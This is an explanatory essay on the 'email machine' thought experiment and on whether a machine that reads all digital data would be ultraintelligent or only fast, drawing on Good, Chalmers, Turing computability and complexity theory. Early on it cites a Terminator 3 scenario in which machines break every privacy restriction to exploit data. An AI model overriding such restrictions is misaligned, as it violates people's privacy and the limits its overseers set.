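# Would a machine that reads all digital data be ultraintelligent or only fast?

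## The idea of ultraintelligence and the machine that reads all email

The email machine is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine has access to everyone's email and enough processing power to search all of it for plans of crimes, so that it can stop criminals before they act. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed it in 2012, in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*. They were arguing against belief in the Singularity, the arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than people. Believers expect this to happen through a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.

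The three authors take their scenario from the film *Terminator 3*. Unmanned machines connected to all the digital information on the planet suddenly break through every privacy restriction and exploit what they find. They can then do things that look unprecedentedly "intelligent" (the authors' quotation marks), such as preventing crime. The authors call this information-theoretic super-intelligence. The machine's power comes from having the data and processing it quickly; despite the name, it doesn't depend on information theory, the mathematics of communication. The authors grant that the notion is coherent and that such machines may even be likely. But they deny that the machines would be new in any way that matters, since "no fundamentally new functionality is in play".

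If the machine catches plots that no police force would have caught, is it more intelligent than the police, or has it only read more mail? Here, a machine is merely fast if it produces only what ordinary human minds could produce from the same data with enough time or enough helpers. The email machine might fit that description, since a large enough staff of clerks with the same mailboxes and a few centuries might draw up the same list of plots, though far too late to stop any of them. Someone who thinks that data and speed on such a scale add up to a better mind will see the machine as an early stage of the Singularity, but someone who considers it merely fast need not think the Singularity is any closer.

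### Good's definition and Chalmers's ladder

The word "ultraintelligent" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The important word is "all". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at every such activity outdoes them at this one, and can design a better machine than any person could. The better machine can then do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello leave out that proviso when they quote the passage.)

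Three years earlier, Good (1962) had made a similar argument about cost. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. In the 1965 paper, he argued that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but that doubling the expense would fairly probably yield an ultraintelligent one. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

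Good had also considered the email machine's two ingredients, storage and speed, and he treated neither as the hard part. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and the computers of the 1960s could already store that many. He was happy to give his machine a large information-retrieval installation, mainly because it would add little to the total cost. He thought the difficulty was in recalling the right memory at the right moment, and that the greatest mental achievements needed more than memory. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to work on a vast number of things in parallel.

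Good's remarks on chess lend some support to both sides. He wrote that a program that beats a grandmaster with a stored opening trap has won a "hollow victory", and he suggested shuffling the pieces before each game so that memorised openings would be useless. This seems to support the sceptics. But he also noticed that much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master. If imagination becomes routine that easily, a machine whose only advantage is fast and accurate routine may get further than one would expect.

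Searching email for plots would not by itself make the machine ultraintelligent under Good's 1965 definition, because that is only one intellectual activity and the definition requires all of them, including machine design. The dispute is over whether the data and speed that make the machine good at reading email would also make it good at the other activities.

The philosopher David Chalmers later gave Good's idea the form in which the 2012 chapter attacks it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three terms:

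- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++, "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and thinks the main obstacle is software rather than hardware.

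Two of his working assumptions bear on the email machine. The first is that speed and intelligence are different, so a machine that only gets faster never becomes more intelligent. (He uses a separate term, the speed explosion, for a runaway process in which faster machines design faster machines.) The second is that intelligence can be measured entirely by behaviour, meaning what a system outputs, regardless of whether anything inside it understands. These assumptions are a little hard to reconcile. If only output counts, and a faster machine produces in an afternoon what would take people a thousand years, it is not obvious why its measured intelligence should stay the same. One possible answer is that the measure depends on what the outputs are and not on when they arrive. That seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less so for a warning about a robbery, which is of little use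 after the robbery has happened.

Chalmers's levels measure how far a machine surpasses people, but don't define what surpassing them would consist of. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who brought the word "singularity" into this discussion, called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

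### Algorithms, Turing machines and Moore's law

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello draw on the theory of computation when they say that the email machine has no new functionality, so readers need a few terms from that theory to follow their argument.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in a finite number of steps and that a human being could carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. A function, in mathematics, pairs each input with one output. Addition, for example, pairs 3 and 4 with 7. A function is computable if some algorithm produces the right output for every input.

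Alan Turing made this precise in 1936 with an imaginary device. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. It only follows a fixed table of rules, which specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next for each state and symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of adding 3 and 4. Each number is written as a row of 1s with one extra, so 3 is four 1s and 4 is five, with a 0 between the rows. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, which leaves nine 1s in an unbroken row. It then goes back, erases one more 1 and halts, leaving eight 1s, which represent 7.

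A Turing machine is crude, but most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that it can compute anything that any algorithm can. Turing also proved that there are well-defined problems no such machine can solve.

The definition counts a function as computable if the machine would eventually finish, even if that took longer than the universe will last or more memory than all its atoms could supply. A slow computer with enough memory can therefore compute every function that a faster one can. The email machine runs an algorithm, so in principle a clerk with unlimited paper and time could carry it out line by line and finish with the same names. This supports the view that the machine is only fast. But computability may not be the right measure of what a machine can do, since no such clerk exists.

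The speed comes, or came, from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, which amounts to about a thousandfold increase in twenty years. Moore's law is an observed trend in manufacturing rather than a law of nature, and it describes the number of transistors on a chip without covering what programs can do with them. Some writers on the Singularity had nonetheless used it to predict when superhuman machines would arrive, and the 2012 authors thought this was a symptom of a wider confusion. In their experience, believers confused intelligence with power, by which they meant acquiring information and processing it quickly. The authors invented the email machine to show how naturally talk of ultraintelligence follows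 from that confusion.

### The chapter and its footnote

Selmer Bringsjord is a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, where he directs a laboratory for AI and reasoning. In an interview for Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he said the laboratory works where AI meets logic. In 2012, Alexander Bringsjord worked at Motalen, a company also in Troy, and Bello worked at the US Office of Naval Research. An earlier abstract by the two Bringsjords alone has the same title as the chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, but does not include the email machine. The chapter includes it only in the last of its fourteen footnotes.

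Fideism is the view that one ought to believe something despite having little or no evidence for it. The chapter's main argument is that belief in the Singularity is fideist, because the alternatives fail. Like the miracles of Christianity, the Singularity is a momentous event that nobody alive has seen and that lies well away from the present. The authors recognise three ways to believe in such an event. A rationalist has a valid deductive argument whose premises are at least probable, an empiricist has the evidence of the senses, and any other believer is a fideist. Nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, so the belief can't be empiricist. Chalmers's argument is valid, but the authors find its premises neither certain nor evident nor beyond reasonable doubt. They allow, for instance, that human minds may process information in ways no Turing machine can match, in which case ordinary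 computers would never equal them.

That leaves the modest claim that the premises are probable. The paper calls them improbable because AI had so little to show after such a long history, but concedes that this "isn't much of an argument". It then argues that people who predict machines more intelligent than humans should be able to say what the difference is, and that none of them had. The email machine is part of this second argument. A believer might answer that the difference would be plain from what the machines did, such as beating everyone at chess or scoring higher on intelligence tests, and the footnote addresses a tempting answer of that kind. The paper concludes that those who expect the Singularity do so on faith, not that it will never come.

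Eden and colleagues printed two replies after the chapter, neither of which discussed the email machine. Vinge objected to the standard of proof, arguing that pure rationalism is little use outside mathematics and that technology forecasters have to work with scenarios. He agreed that the software of 2012 would not become superintelligent by running very fast, but said the proper comparison was a machine of human ability running fast. Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, criticized the suggestion that minds outdo Turing machines, which he attributed to a habit of thinking humans exceptional.

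### Reading in bulk

In 2012 the example was science fiction both because of privacy laws and because machines were bad at understanding text. Bringsjord and Bringsjord had argued against the Singularity by pointing out that a sharp toddler could converse far better than any computer. A program that could only match keywords would have flagged every email containing the word "bomb", including film reviews, and missed plotters who called their attack a birthday party.

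The toddler no longer has that advantage. Language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, now translate, summarise and interpret ordinary messages in bulk. Police in the east of England, investigating a gang that had stolen about £800,000 from cash machines, used an AI tool called Nectar on 24 seized phones. It read more than 100,000 messages and translated them from Romanian in a day, according to tportal's *Razlog za zabrinutost?* (2026), a Croatian news report that draws on the *Guardian*. An official praised only the tool's speed, saying that people would have needed weeks, if not months.

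Other uses come closer to prevention. Khan (2026), in *Is Steven Spielberg's 'Minority Report' Becoming Reality?*, reported two incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, flagged violent users and the authorities received alerts. Those users had been talking to Claude directly, so it was not reading other people's correspondence. Intelligence agencies may be closer to the original idea of a machine that reads all email. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) found that they appear to be using AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, though almost entirely in secret, so the scale is hard to judge from outside. No machine is known to have everyone's email, and the obstacles now are mostly law, encryption and cost.

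## The argument that such a machine would be only fast

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello give the email machine only a few sentences, and they leave one step of their argument unstated. With that step included, the argument runs:

1. People who believe in the Singularity come close to equating intelligence with power, meaning the ability to acquire information combined with processing speed.
2. Machines with enormous power of this kind are coherent and may even be likely.
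3. Such machines bring no fundamentally new functionality.
4. An ultraintelligent machine would have to bring fundamentally new functionality. (This is the implicit premise.)
5. So such machines are not ultraintelligent, and the case for the Singularity gains nothing from them.

The conclusion rests on premises 3 and 4. Premise 1 is an explanation of why people expect ultraintelligent machines, and the rest of the argument could hold even if it were wrong. Premise 2 is a concession. Without premise 4, someone who expects ultraintelligent machines could accept everything else and answer that such a machine needs no new functionality, because it could do the old things far better. The second half of the conclusion also needs more support than it gets, since a machine that isn't ultraintelligent might still help build one that is.

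For premise 1 the authors offer only their own experience of talking to believers, but the premise has some merit. Bringsjord later co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, which lists an argument from hardware as one of the two main arguments for the Singularity. Its example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reasoned in 1999 that because hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, robots will soon surpass people at everything from running companies to writing novels. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil, another champion of the hardware argument, didn't treat every fast machine as a step beyond human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a 2005 passage in which Kurzweil describes "narrow AI", meaning systems that do one specific job. He remarks that they often work much faster than people and can handle thousands of variables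 at once, which fits the email machine rather well.

### The demand for a stated difference

The footnote uses the Singularity argument itself to support the chapter's demand that believers say how a machine more intelligent than humans would differ from humans. The authors write L(M) for the level of intelligence of a machine M, or of a class of machines, and HI for human intelligence. For the sake of argument, they count humans as computing machines made of carbon. Chalmers's premises imply that L(HI) < L(AI+), so a believer who calls those premises probable is claiming to know that machines with a higher L will probably arrive. The authors think nobody can know this without knowing what the difference in L consists in.

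They also require the believer to state the difference in terms of which functions each class can compute.

One can object that people often know that a difference exists without knowing what it is. Someone who has never learned chess can see from tournament results that one player is stronger than another, yet have no idea what the stronger player does differently. One possible reply is that tournaments provide evidence, whereas a machine that doesn't exist yet has no results. This reply seems fair against someone who predicts AI+ by reasoning alone, but it is less convincing against someone who has watched a series of machines improve and expects the improvement to continue.

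A more serious problem is that the believer must name a function that AI+ computes and people can't. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any algorithm, so the believer could never name such a function, however intelligent AI+ turned out to be, and the failure to name one would not be evidence about AI+. To be fair to the believer, the demand must be about something narrower than what a machine can compute in principle.

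### The chess players and the traffic machine

Besides chess and intelligence tests, the authors expect believers to mention the satisfiability problem, because an ultraintelligent machine might solve more cases of it in a reasonable time than people have. The problem is to determine whether a formula made of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of which statements are true and which are false. The authors reply to such examples in two ways, each with its own thought experiment.

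In the first, aliens land and announce that they can play invincible chess. They use an algorithm people have long known, but run it on faster hardware, perhaps implanted in their bodies. The algorithm works backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Any other position is a draw. Someone who had labelled every position could play perfectly by looking up the labels, but no hardware on Earth could finish the labelling. The authors say they wouldn't be very impressed by the aliens, and wouldn't conclude that ultraintelligent machines had arrived if the aliens turned out to be computing machines.

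Bringsjord made a similar point about chess in the 2022 interview with Mind Matters. He said that a fixed algorithm solves the game completely, and that most of what people praise as intelligent has no such algorithm. He said the same of Go, and added that even a bunch of turtles could follow the algorithm.

The example is persuasive because the aliens contribute only hardware. But the programs that beat human champions don't work like this, since no computer could run the perfect algorithm to the end. Nobody has a perfect algorithm for reading email either, because no rule determines which messages are plans for a crime in the way that the rules of chess determine which positions are checkmate. The authors give their machine the processing power to check the mail, but leave out how it does the checking. In the interview, Bringsjord himself said that finding the right process is harder than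 building hardware to run it quickly, and accused people who predict superhuman AI from hardware of having a "hardware fetish". If he is right, somebody has to do the harder part before the email machine can exist, and the aliens did nothing comparable.

The authors' second reply is that AI research is already producing machines of the kind the believer describes, and nobody regards them as a great leap beyond human intelligence. The authors expected that computers would soon be able to process, in real time, all the data needed to coordinate the driving of every vehicle on the planet. They call such machines fast processors, not ultraintelligent, and say that "their core functionality is rather trivial".

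Driving one car is indeed ordinary, since a large share of adults can do it. Coordinating every car on Earth is a different job, which no person has ever done, because the best route for each car depends on where all the others are going. Whether the functionality is trivial depends on whether one describes the machine as steering a car many times over or as running the world's traffic as a single system. The same is true of the email machine, which one can describe as reading a letter many times over or as protecting a whole country from crime. The authors prefer the smaller description in both cases but don't argue for it.

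### What "functionality" could mean

The paper doesn't define functionality. It could mean the functions a system can compute in principle, the functions it can compute in a feasible time, or the tasks it can perform. Premises 3 and 4 look quite different depending on which is meant.

Computability in principle fits the authors' wording best, since they ask for a difference in computable functions. In *Comments on Bringsjord’s “Logicist Remarks”*, Rapaport (2018) sorts digital computation into three levels. Sub-Turing devices, such as finite-state automata, can compute less than a Turing machine. Turing machines and their equivalents form the second level. Super-Turing devices, such as oracle machines, could compute more. (An oracle machine is an imaginary Turing machine that can consult an outside source for answers, including answers no algorithm could produce.) The email machine is at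 the Turing level, where the imaginary clerk with unlimited paper and time can match it, so premise 3 is true almost automatically. Rapaport puts interactive computing at the super-Turing level, and the email machine presumably takes in new messages while it works. But the clerk can open new mail too, so this gives the machine no advantage.

Premise 4 then becomes very hard to accept, because it would mean that no ordinary computer could be ultraintelligent, even one that outdid every human at every intellectual activity and so satisfied Good's definition. Bringsjord seems willing to accept this consequence. In another 2012 paper, *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle*, he argued against Chalmers from the theory of computation. As Chalmers summarises the argument, Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing ones, so a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never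 reach AI++. Bringsjord and his co-author made the same point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their example was a linear-bounded automaton, a Turing machine with only as much tape as its input takes up, which can't create a full Turing machine. In the interview with Mind Matters, he called the Singularity a "mathematical impossibility" for this reason and said that believers could appeal only to speed.

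Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If humans are Turing-level systems, so are mice and apes, and the whole range from a mouse to Einstein fits inside one class. Bringsjord had given no reason to think humans are near the top of that class. Chalmers also doubted that the theorem applies to real machines, because it covers machines that have only their internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can match, an ordinary AI that could observe and manipulate them might use them to build a super-Turing machine. The encyclopedia's example seems open to a similar reply, since a computer with very little memory could still run a factory that makes memory chips.

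Bringsjord's remarks on speed support Chalmers here, perhaps unintentionally. He asked Mind Matters's listeners whether people consider Aristotle smart because he worked quickly. Nobody knows how long Aristotle took to work out the first system of logic, and nobody would think less of it if the key insight had taken a month. Picasso was famously fast, but Bringsjord didn't think this made him better than Rembrandt. This is a good argument against equating intelligence with speed. But Aristotle was presumably more intelligent than most of his contemporaries, and he didn't belong to a higher computational class than they did. So one mind can surpass another in something other than speed or computational class, and a machine that stays within the Turing level might surpass people in that way too.

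If the limit is feasible time, premise 4 is more plausible, because it is reasonable to expect an ultraintelligent machine to work out things that people could not work out in the time they will actually have. But premise 3 is harder to defend, because no human organisation could read everyone's mail and list the plots before the plotters acted.

Even so, a large increase in speed can make little difference to what a computer can solve. The simplest way to solve a satisfiability problem is to try every combination of true and false, and n statements have 2ⁿ combinations. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more statements in the same time. A better method might achieve far more on the old hardware. The authors could say that handling ten more statements is new functionality but not *fundamentally* new, although they would then have to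 explain to believers where fundamentally new functionality begins.

The last possibility, the tasks a system can perform, is closest to how people normally talk about intelligence. In the common framework that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises, a superintelligent system has to exceed human intelligence in practically all domains. Premise 3 is plausible if the task is to read a letter and judge whether the writer is planning a crime, which any detective can do, but less plausible if the task is to prevent crimes across a whole country.

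Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at activities they already engage in. Contrary to premise 4, a machine that was far better than any human at mathematics, engineering, law and everything else would qualify without performing any new kind of task. Premise 4 has some appeal here as well, because a machine with one ordinary skill is obviously not ultraintelligent. One could keep the premise by counting much better performance of an old task as new functionality, but then the email machine has some new functionality, since it would catch far more plotters than any police force.

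The argument might work better without the requirement of novelty. The email machine does one thing, and an ultraintelligent machine has to do practically everything, so the email machine isn't ultraintelligent. But this version of the argument no longer depends on speed or data, since a slow machine with one skill would fail for the same reason.

### A test for being merely fast

Testing what a machine produces may be easier than settling what functionality means. The definition of "merely fast" becomes a usable test when applied to a single output, such as a list of planned robberies. The machine was merely fast if a large enough staff of ordinary, competent people would eventually produce a list at least as good from the same data. A machine can therefore be merely fast at one job and more than that at another.

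The staff have to use their own methods and judgment. If they could carry out the machine's program by hand, every computer would count as merely fast, and the comparison would amount to a test of computability in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room, answering questions written in Chinese by following a rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back. He meant this to show that computers don't understand language, and people still argue about whether it does. But nobody would take the answers as a measure of Searle's own ability in Chinese. In the same way, having clerks work through a program line by line wouldn't show what they could find in a pile of mail by their own methods.

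The staff also have to start from what people know now. Otherwise, given unlimited centuries, they could found new sciences, and hardly anything would be beyond them. So if they would first have to invent a method that nobody has, the machine was more than fast. Some cases remain borderline, because almost any long investigation involves a little invention.

Finally, the test does not count how late a warning comes. This condition favours the sceptics most, and anyone who thinks a warning has to come in time will reject it.

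By this test the alien chess players are merely fast, because people already know the algorithm. The traffic machine probably is too. A large staff using today's route-planning methods could work out good instructions for one second of the world's traffic, though it would take them years. The verdict on the email machine depends on what it finds. If two people discuss a robbery in plain words, any clerk who reads the messages will see it. But if the machine correctly identified a plot from a pattern that no reader would recognise, even with all the messages side by side and every known statistical method, it would have done something that extra clerks could not.

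Investigators could run a small version of the test by giving experienced detectives a sample of complete mailboxes, some with plots that the machine had found and some without, and months to search them. The mailboxes would have to be complete because picking out the relevant messages is part of the job. If the detectives found the same plots, that would be good evidence that the machine was only fast. If they kept missing plots that later turned out to be real, sceptics would have to explain how a machine that was only fast had found them.

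### Programming in 2012 and since

One piece of evidence in the chapter is now out of date. To show how little AI had achieved, the authors chose automatic programming, one of the field's original goals. They wrote that in 2012 no machine could take a standard mathematical description of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and produce a program that computes it, even for functions as simple as those in an introductory programming class. Computers moved information far faster than the brain does, but they could not solve problems "at the level of a mediocre novice".

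The word "arbitrary" makes the challenge too hard even for human programmers, because it includes functions that no program can compute, such as the one that gives 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. The version about novices is reasonable, and Vinge thought in his reply that the software of 2012 could already compete with people at it.

Whoever was right about 2012, machines passed the novice's level long ago. Language models now write working programs from descriptions in ordinary English and easily solve exercises from an introductory class. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a commentator's list of signs of artificial superintelligence, includes a much larger project from November 2026. One engineer used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 AI subagents for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they built a bootable prototype operating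 system with drivers, file storage, a graphical interface and an installer.

This removes the paper's evidence that AI was paralysed, but it doesn't refute the footnote. Programmers have written operating systems before. A thousand agents working for eight days would do about 22 years of work if all of them were busy throughout, and a human team could presumably have produced a similar prototype in time. By the test above, the agents may have been merely fast. Still, programming matters more to this dispute than reading email does. The paper described its challenge as producing "a new computing machine" for each function, and Good's argument depends on machines that can design machines.

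In the interview with Mind Matters, Bringsjord also predicted that a machine could not instantly turn a single sentence into a coherent and somewhat gripping 500-word story, unless it plagiarised something on the internet. He gave machines "no chance" of answering an arithmetic problem: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more would bring the total to the seventh prime number, and why? The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine. Current language models can explain this in a few seconds. They also write short stories on request, though readers may disagree about how gripping the stories are.

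## What would count as a new function?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello ask believers to name a function that superhuman machines could compute and people could not. A program is a finite text, so one could list every possible program in order of length. The functions on the natural numbers are too numerous to list, so nearly all of them have no program, and people can't compute them. Digital computers can't compute them either, and the clerk with unlimited paper and time can compute every function that a digital computer can. So if functionality means computability in principle, believers can't name a function of the kind requested.

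The same criterion puts a genius such as Isaac Newton level with an average adult, because with unlimited time the adult can discover things as well as follow instructions. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a case that the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a letter of 1956. Take a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, and ask whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in that system. One can settle this without any talent by writing out every string of up to n symbols and checking whether any of them is a valid proof. The adult would eventually find every proof that Newton could have written in that system, so by this criterion Newton did not surpass an average adult at mathematics.

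That seems to prove too much. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 4, which demands fundamentally new functionality, applies only to the step from human to superhuman intelligence, and that ordinary differences between people rest on something else. The defender would then need to explain why a machine couldn't surpass Newton in that other respect, as Aristotle surpassed his contemporaries.

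Excluding pencil and paper doesn't make the test more useful. Aaronson asks in a note why those aids should be legitimate if a computer isn't, and what the unaided mind can compute. He cites work by Drucker, who showed that people can use a collection of stock photographs to extend their memory for mental calculation. Hardly anyone can multiply two 100-digit numbers without writing anything down, so by this standard even a cheap home computer from the 1980s had new functionality. Nearly all digital computers would meet the standard, whereas none would if people were allowed unlimited paper. We learn little about ultraintelligence from either result.

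### Minds beyond the Turing limit

The chapter in Eden and colleagues can avoid this problem by denying that human minds are limited to what Turing machines can compute. It mentions infinite-time Turing machines, which Hamkins and Lewis described in 2000 and which can complete infinitely many steps and then keep working. To find out whether a program ever halts, an ordinary Turing machine can run it and report if it halts, but if the program runs forever, the machine never reaches a point where it can report that. An infinite-time machine can run the program through infinitely many steps, writing a mark if it halts, and then check for the mark. If human minds worked like this, people could compute functions that no digital computer can.

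The chapter uses the idea only to show that human-level AI is not certain to arrive. The authors suppose that people are infinite-time machines, and that both AI and the process of building it are ordinary digital computation. These suppositions are consistent, and together they imply that AI never reaches the human level. They then go a little further and say that the view of minds as more than Turing machines is not wrong beyond reasonable doubt. They cite Bringsjord and Zenzen's 2003 book *Superminds*, whose subtitle says that people harness "hypercomputation", the usual name for computing beyond the Turing limit.

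In his reply, Anissimov asked what basis the chapter had for claiming that people outdo Turing machines. This isn't quite fair, since the chapter supposes this without asserting it. He argues that almost all cognitive scientists take intelligence to be a collection of mental routines, which he calls fuzzy algorithms. By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, so he concludes that it can be intelligent. He adds that Occam's razor favours treating the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine, and he compares the alternative to the old belief that an immaterial soul animates the body. Anissimov is probably right about where most experts stand. But anyone who thinks that minds hypercompute would deny that all their routines are algorithms, so the argument won't persuade the people it is aimed at.

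Aaronson makes a better argument, though against the physicist Roger Penrose rather than Bringsjord. It concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. People usually decide that someone is conscious after a short conversation, and Aaronson generously allows 10²⁰ bits. Only finitely many conversations fit within that limit, so one can imagine a table that lists each one with what a given person would say next. The table would be much too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, and looking up an entry in a finite table is among the simplest things a computer can do. So if something fundamental prevents computers from passing the test, it has nothing to do with computability.

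The argument extends to anything a person does in a lifetime that a finite record can capture. Even if people had infinite-time minds, a Turing machine could have produced any finite record of their behaviour, so the difference between them and the machine would have to be internal.

Penrose argued, following the philosopher John Lucas, that human mathematicians can see that certain rules of proof are consistent, whereas Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a computer that works by those rules from doing so. Critics replied that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency (Gottlob Frege trusted a system that turned out to be inconsistent) and that the theorem doesn't stop a computer that is also allowed to make mistakes from doing the same. Penrose said that the lookup table could only be right by chance and without understanding. Aaronson considers this a retreat, because Penrose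 had set out to find a task that people can perform and computers can't, but ended up appealing to what goes on inside. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have claimed instead that every program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. That claim isn't trivially false, though Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for it and saw little hope of a proof.

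Hypercomputation also supports premise 4 less than one might expect. If every human mind exceeds the Turing limit, Newton and the average adult still belong to the same class, so the criterion still doesn't distinguish them. Minds that powerful would also be oddly bad at arithmetic. A mind that could complete infinitely many steps could factor any number by trying every possible divisor, but as Aaronson points out, computers are clearly better at factoring than people.

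### Polynomial and exponential time

Once computers became common in the 1960s, computer scientists found that almost every problem anyone wanted to solve was computable, so they turned their attention from computability to whether a computer could solve a problem in a reasonable time. This led to computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory that a problem needs increases with n, the size of the problem.

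Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows at least exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, n² steps take less than a trillionth of a second whether n is 50, 100 or 150. An algorithm with 2ⁿ steps takes about a thousandth of a second when n is 50, 40,000 years when n is 100, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ years when n is 150.

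The boundary between efficient and inefficient algorithms is a convention, and extreme cases can make it look silly. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, though it is useless in practice, and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, though it would be quite fast. Such cases rarely arise. Aaronson defends the distinction as a middle ground. He argues that the difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of technology to interest a philosopher, but the difference between finite and infinite is too coarse, because it leaves out things people care about, such as how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one.

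A puzzle in Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, shows how large that last difference can be. A conference organiser has 400 philosophers, 100 beds and a list of pairs who do not get along. Checking a proposed guest list means looking at 4,950 pairs, which one person could do in a few days. Finding a list by trial and error could mean going through about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible lists. (The paper gives 3 × 10²⁷, which is far too low, but the correct figure only strengthens the point.) NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

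A better idea can remove exponential growth in particular cases, which faster hardware can't do. Aaronson gives the example of asking whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. This can be written as a satisfiability problem, a long formula that can be made true only if some arrangement works. The satisfiability programs of 2011 would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps, while a person would notice that there are more pigeons than holes and stop. Aaronson thought then that people were still far better than computers at noticing such patterns, and might keep an advantage in proving theorems and designing algorithms. AI systems have since done important work in both areas. But the example still shows why speed is different from method, since a computer running the same programs a billion times faster would also have failed to finish.

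This matters for premise 3, the claim that the email machine has no fundamentally new functionality. If new functionality means solving in polynomial time what people can solve only in exponential time, then faster hardware alone can never supply it, because the algorithm's running time still grows at the same rate with the size of the problem. This definition presumably helps the chapter's argument, since it provides a principled reason, which the chapter lacks, to say that handling ten more statements in a satisfiability problem is not fundamentally new. But it also gives believers something the chapter says they lack, a description of how a machine could surpass people without leaving the Turing level, by having efficient methods where people have only slow ones.

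### The hardware for perfect chess

The aliens' algorithm for invincible chess has to label every legal position, of which there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ by a common estimate. A computer that labelled 10¹⁸ positions a second would need roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁹ years, more than a billion times the age of the universe. Even the fastest supercomputers would take longer, because they perform roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second and labelling a position takes many operations.

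To finish in a year, the aliens would need hardware about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ times faster. If computer speed kept doubling every two years, people would reach that speed in a little under 130 years. Storage may be the bigger obstacle. Even if the aliens could record each label on a single atom of silicon, the atoms would form a ball about 270 kilometres across, far too large to implant in anyone's body.

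The aliens could save memory by working out each move afresh. Šekrst and Skansi remark that a computation can reuse space but not time. A chess program that explores one line of play at a time and then erases its record of that line needs very little memory, but it takes far longer because it analyses the same positions repeatedly when different routes lead to them. The aliens could save both time and memory because they need only one good move in each position where it is their turn, and can ignore everything that follows from their other moves. But then they have to guess which moves are good before they have finished the labelling, and good guesses come from judgment about chess.

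Even if the authors are right not to admire the chess, they may be wrong to be unimpressed by the hardware. Whoever built it has far surpassed every human engineer at machine design, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on. People would have good reason to suspect that its designers had superior minds, whether the aliens designed it themselves or only found it.

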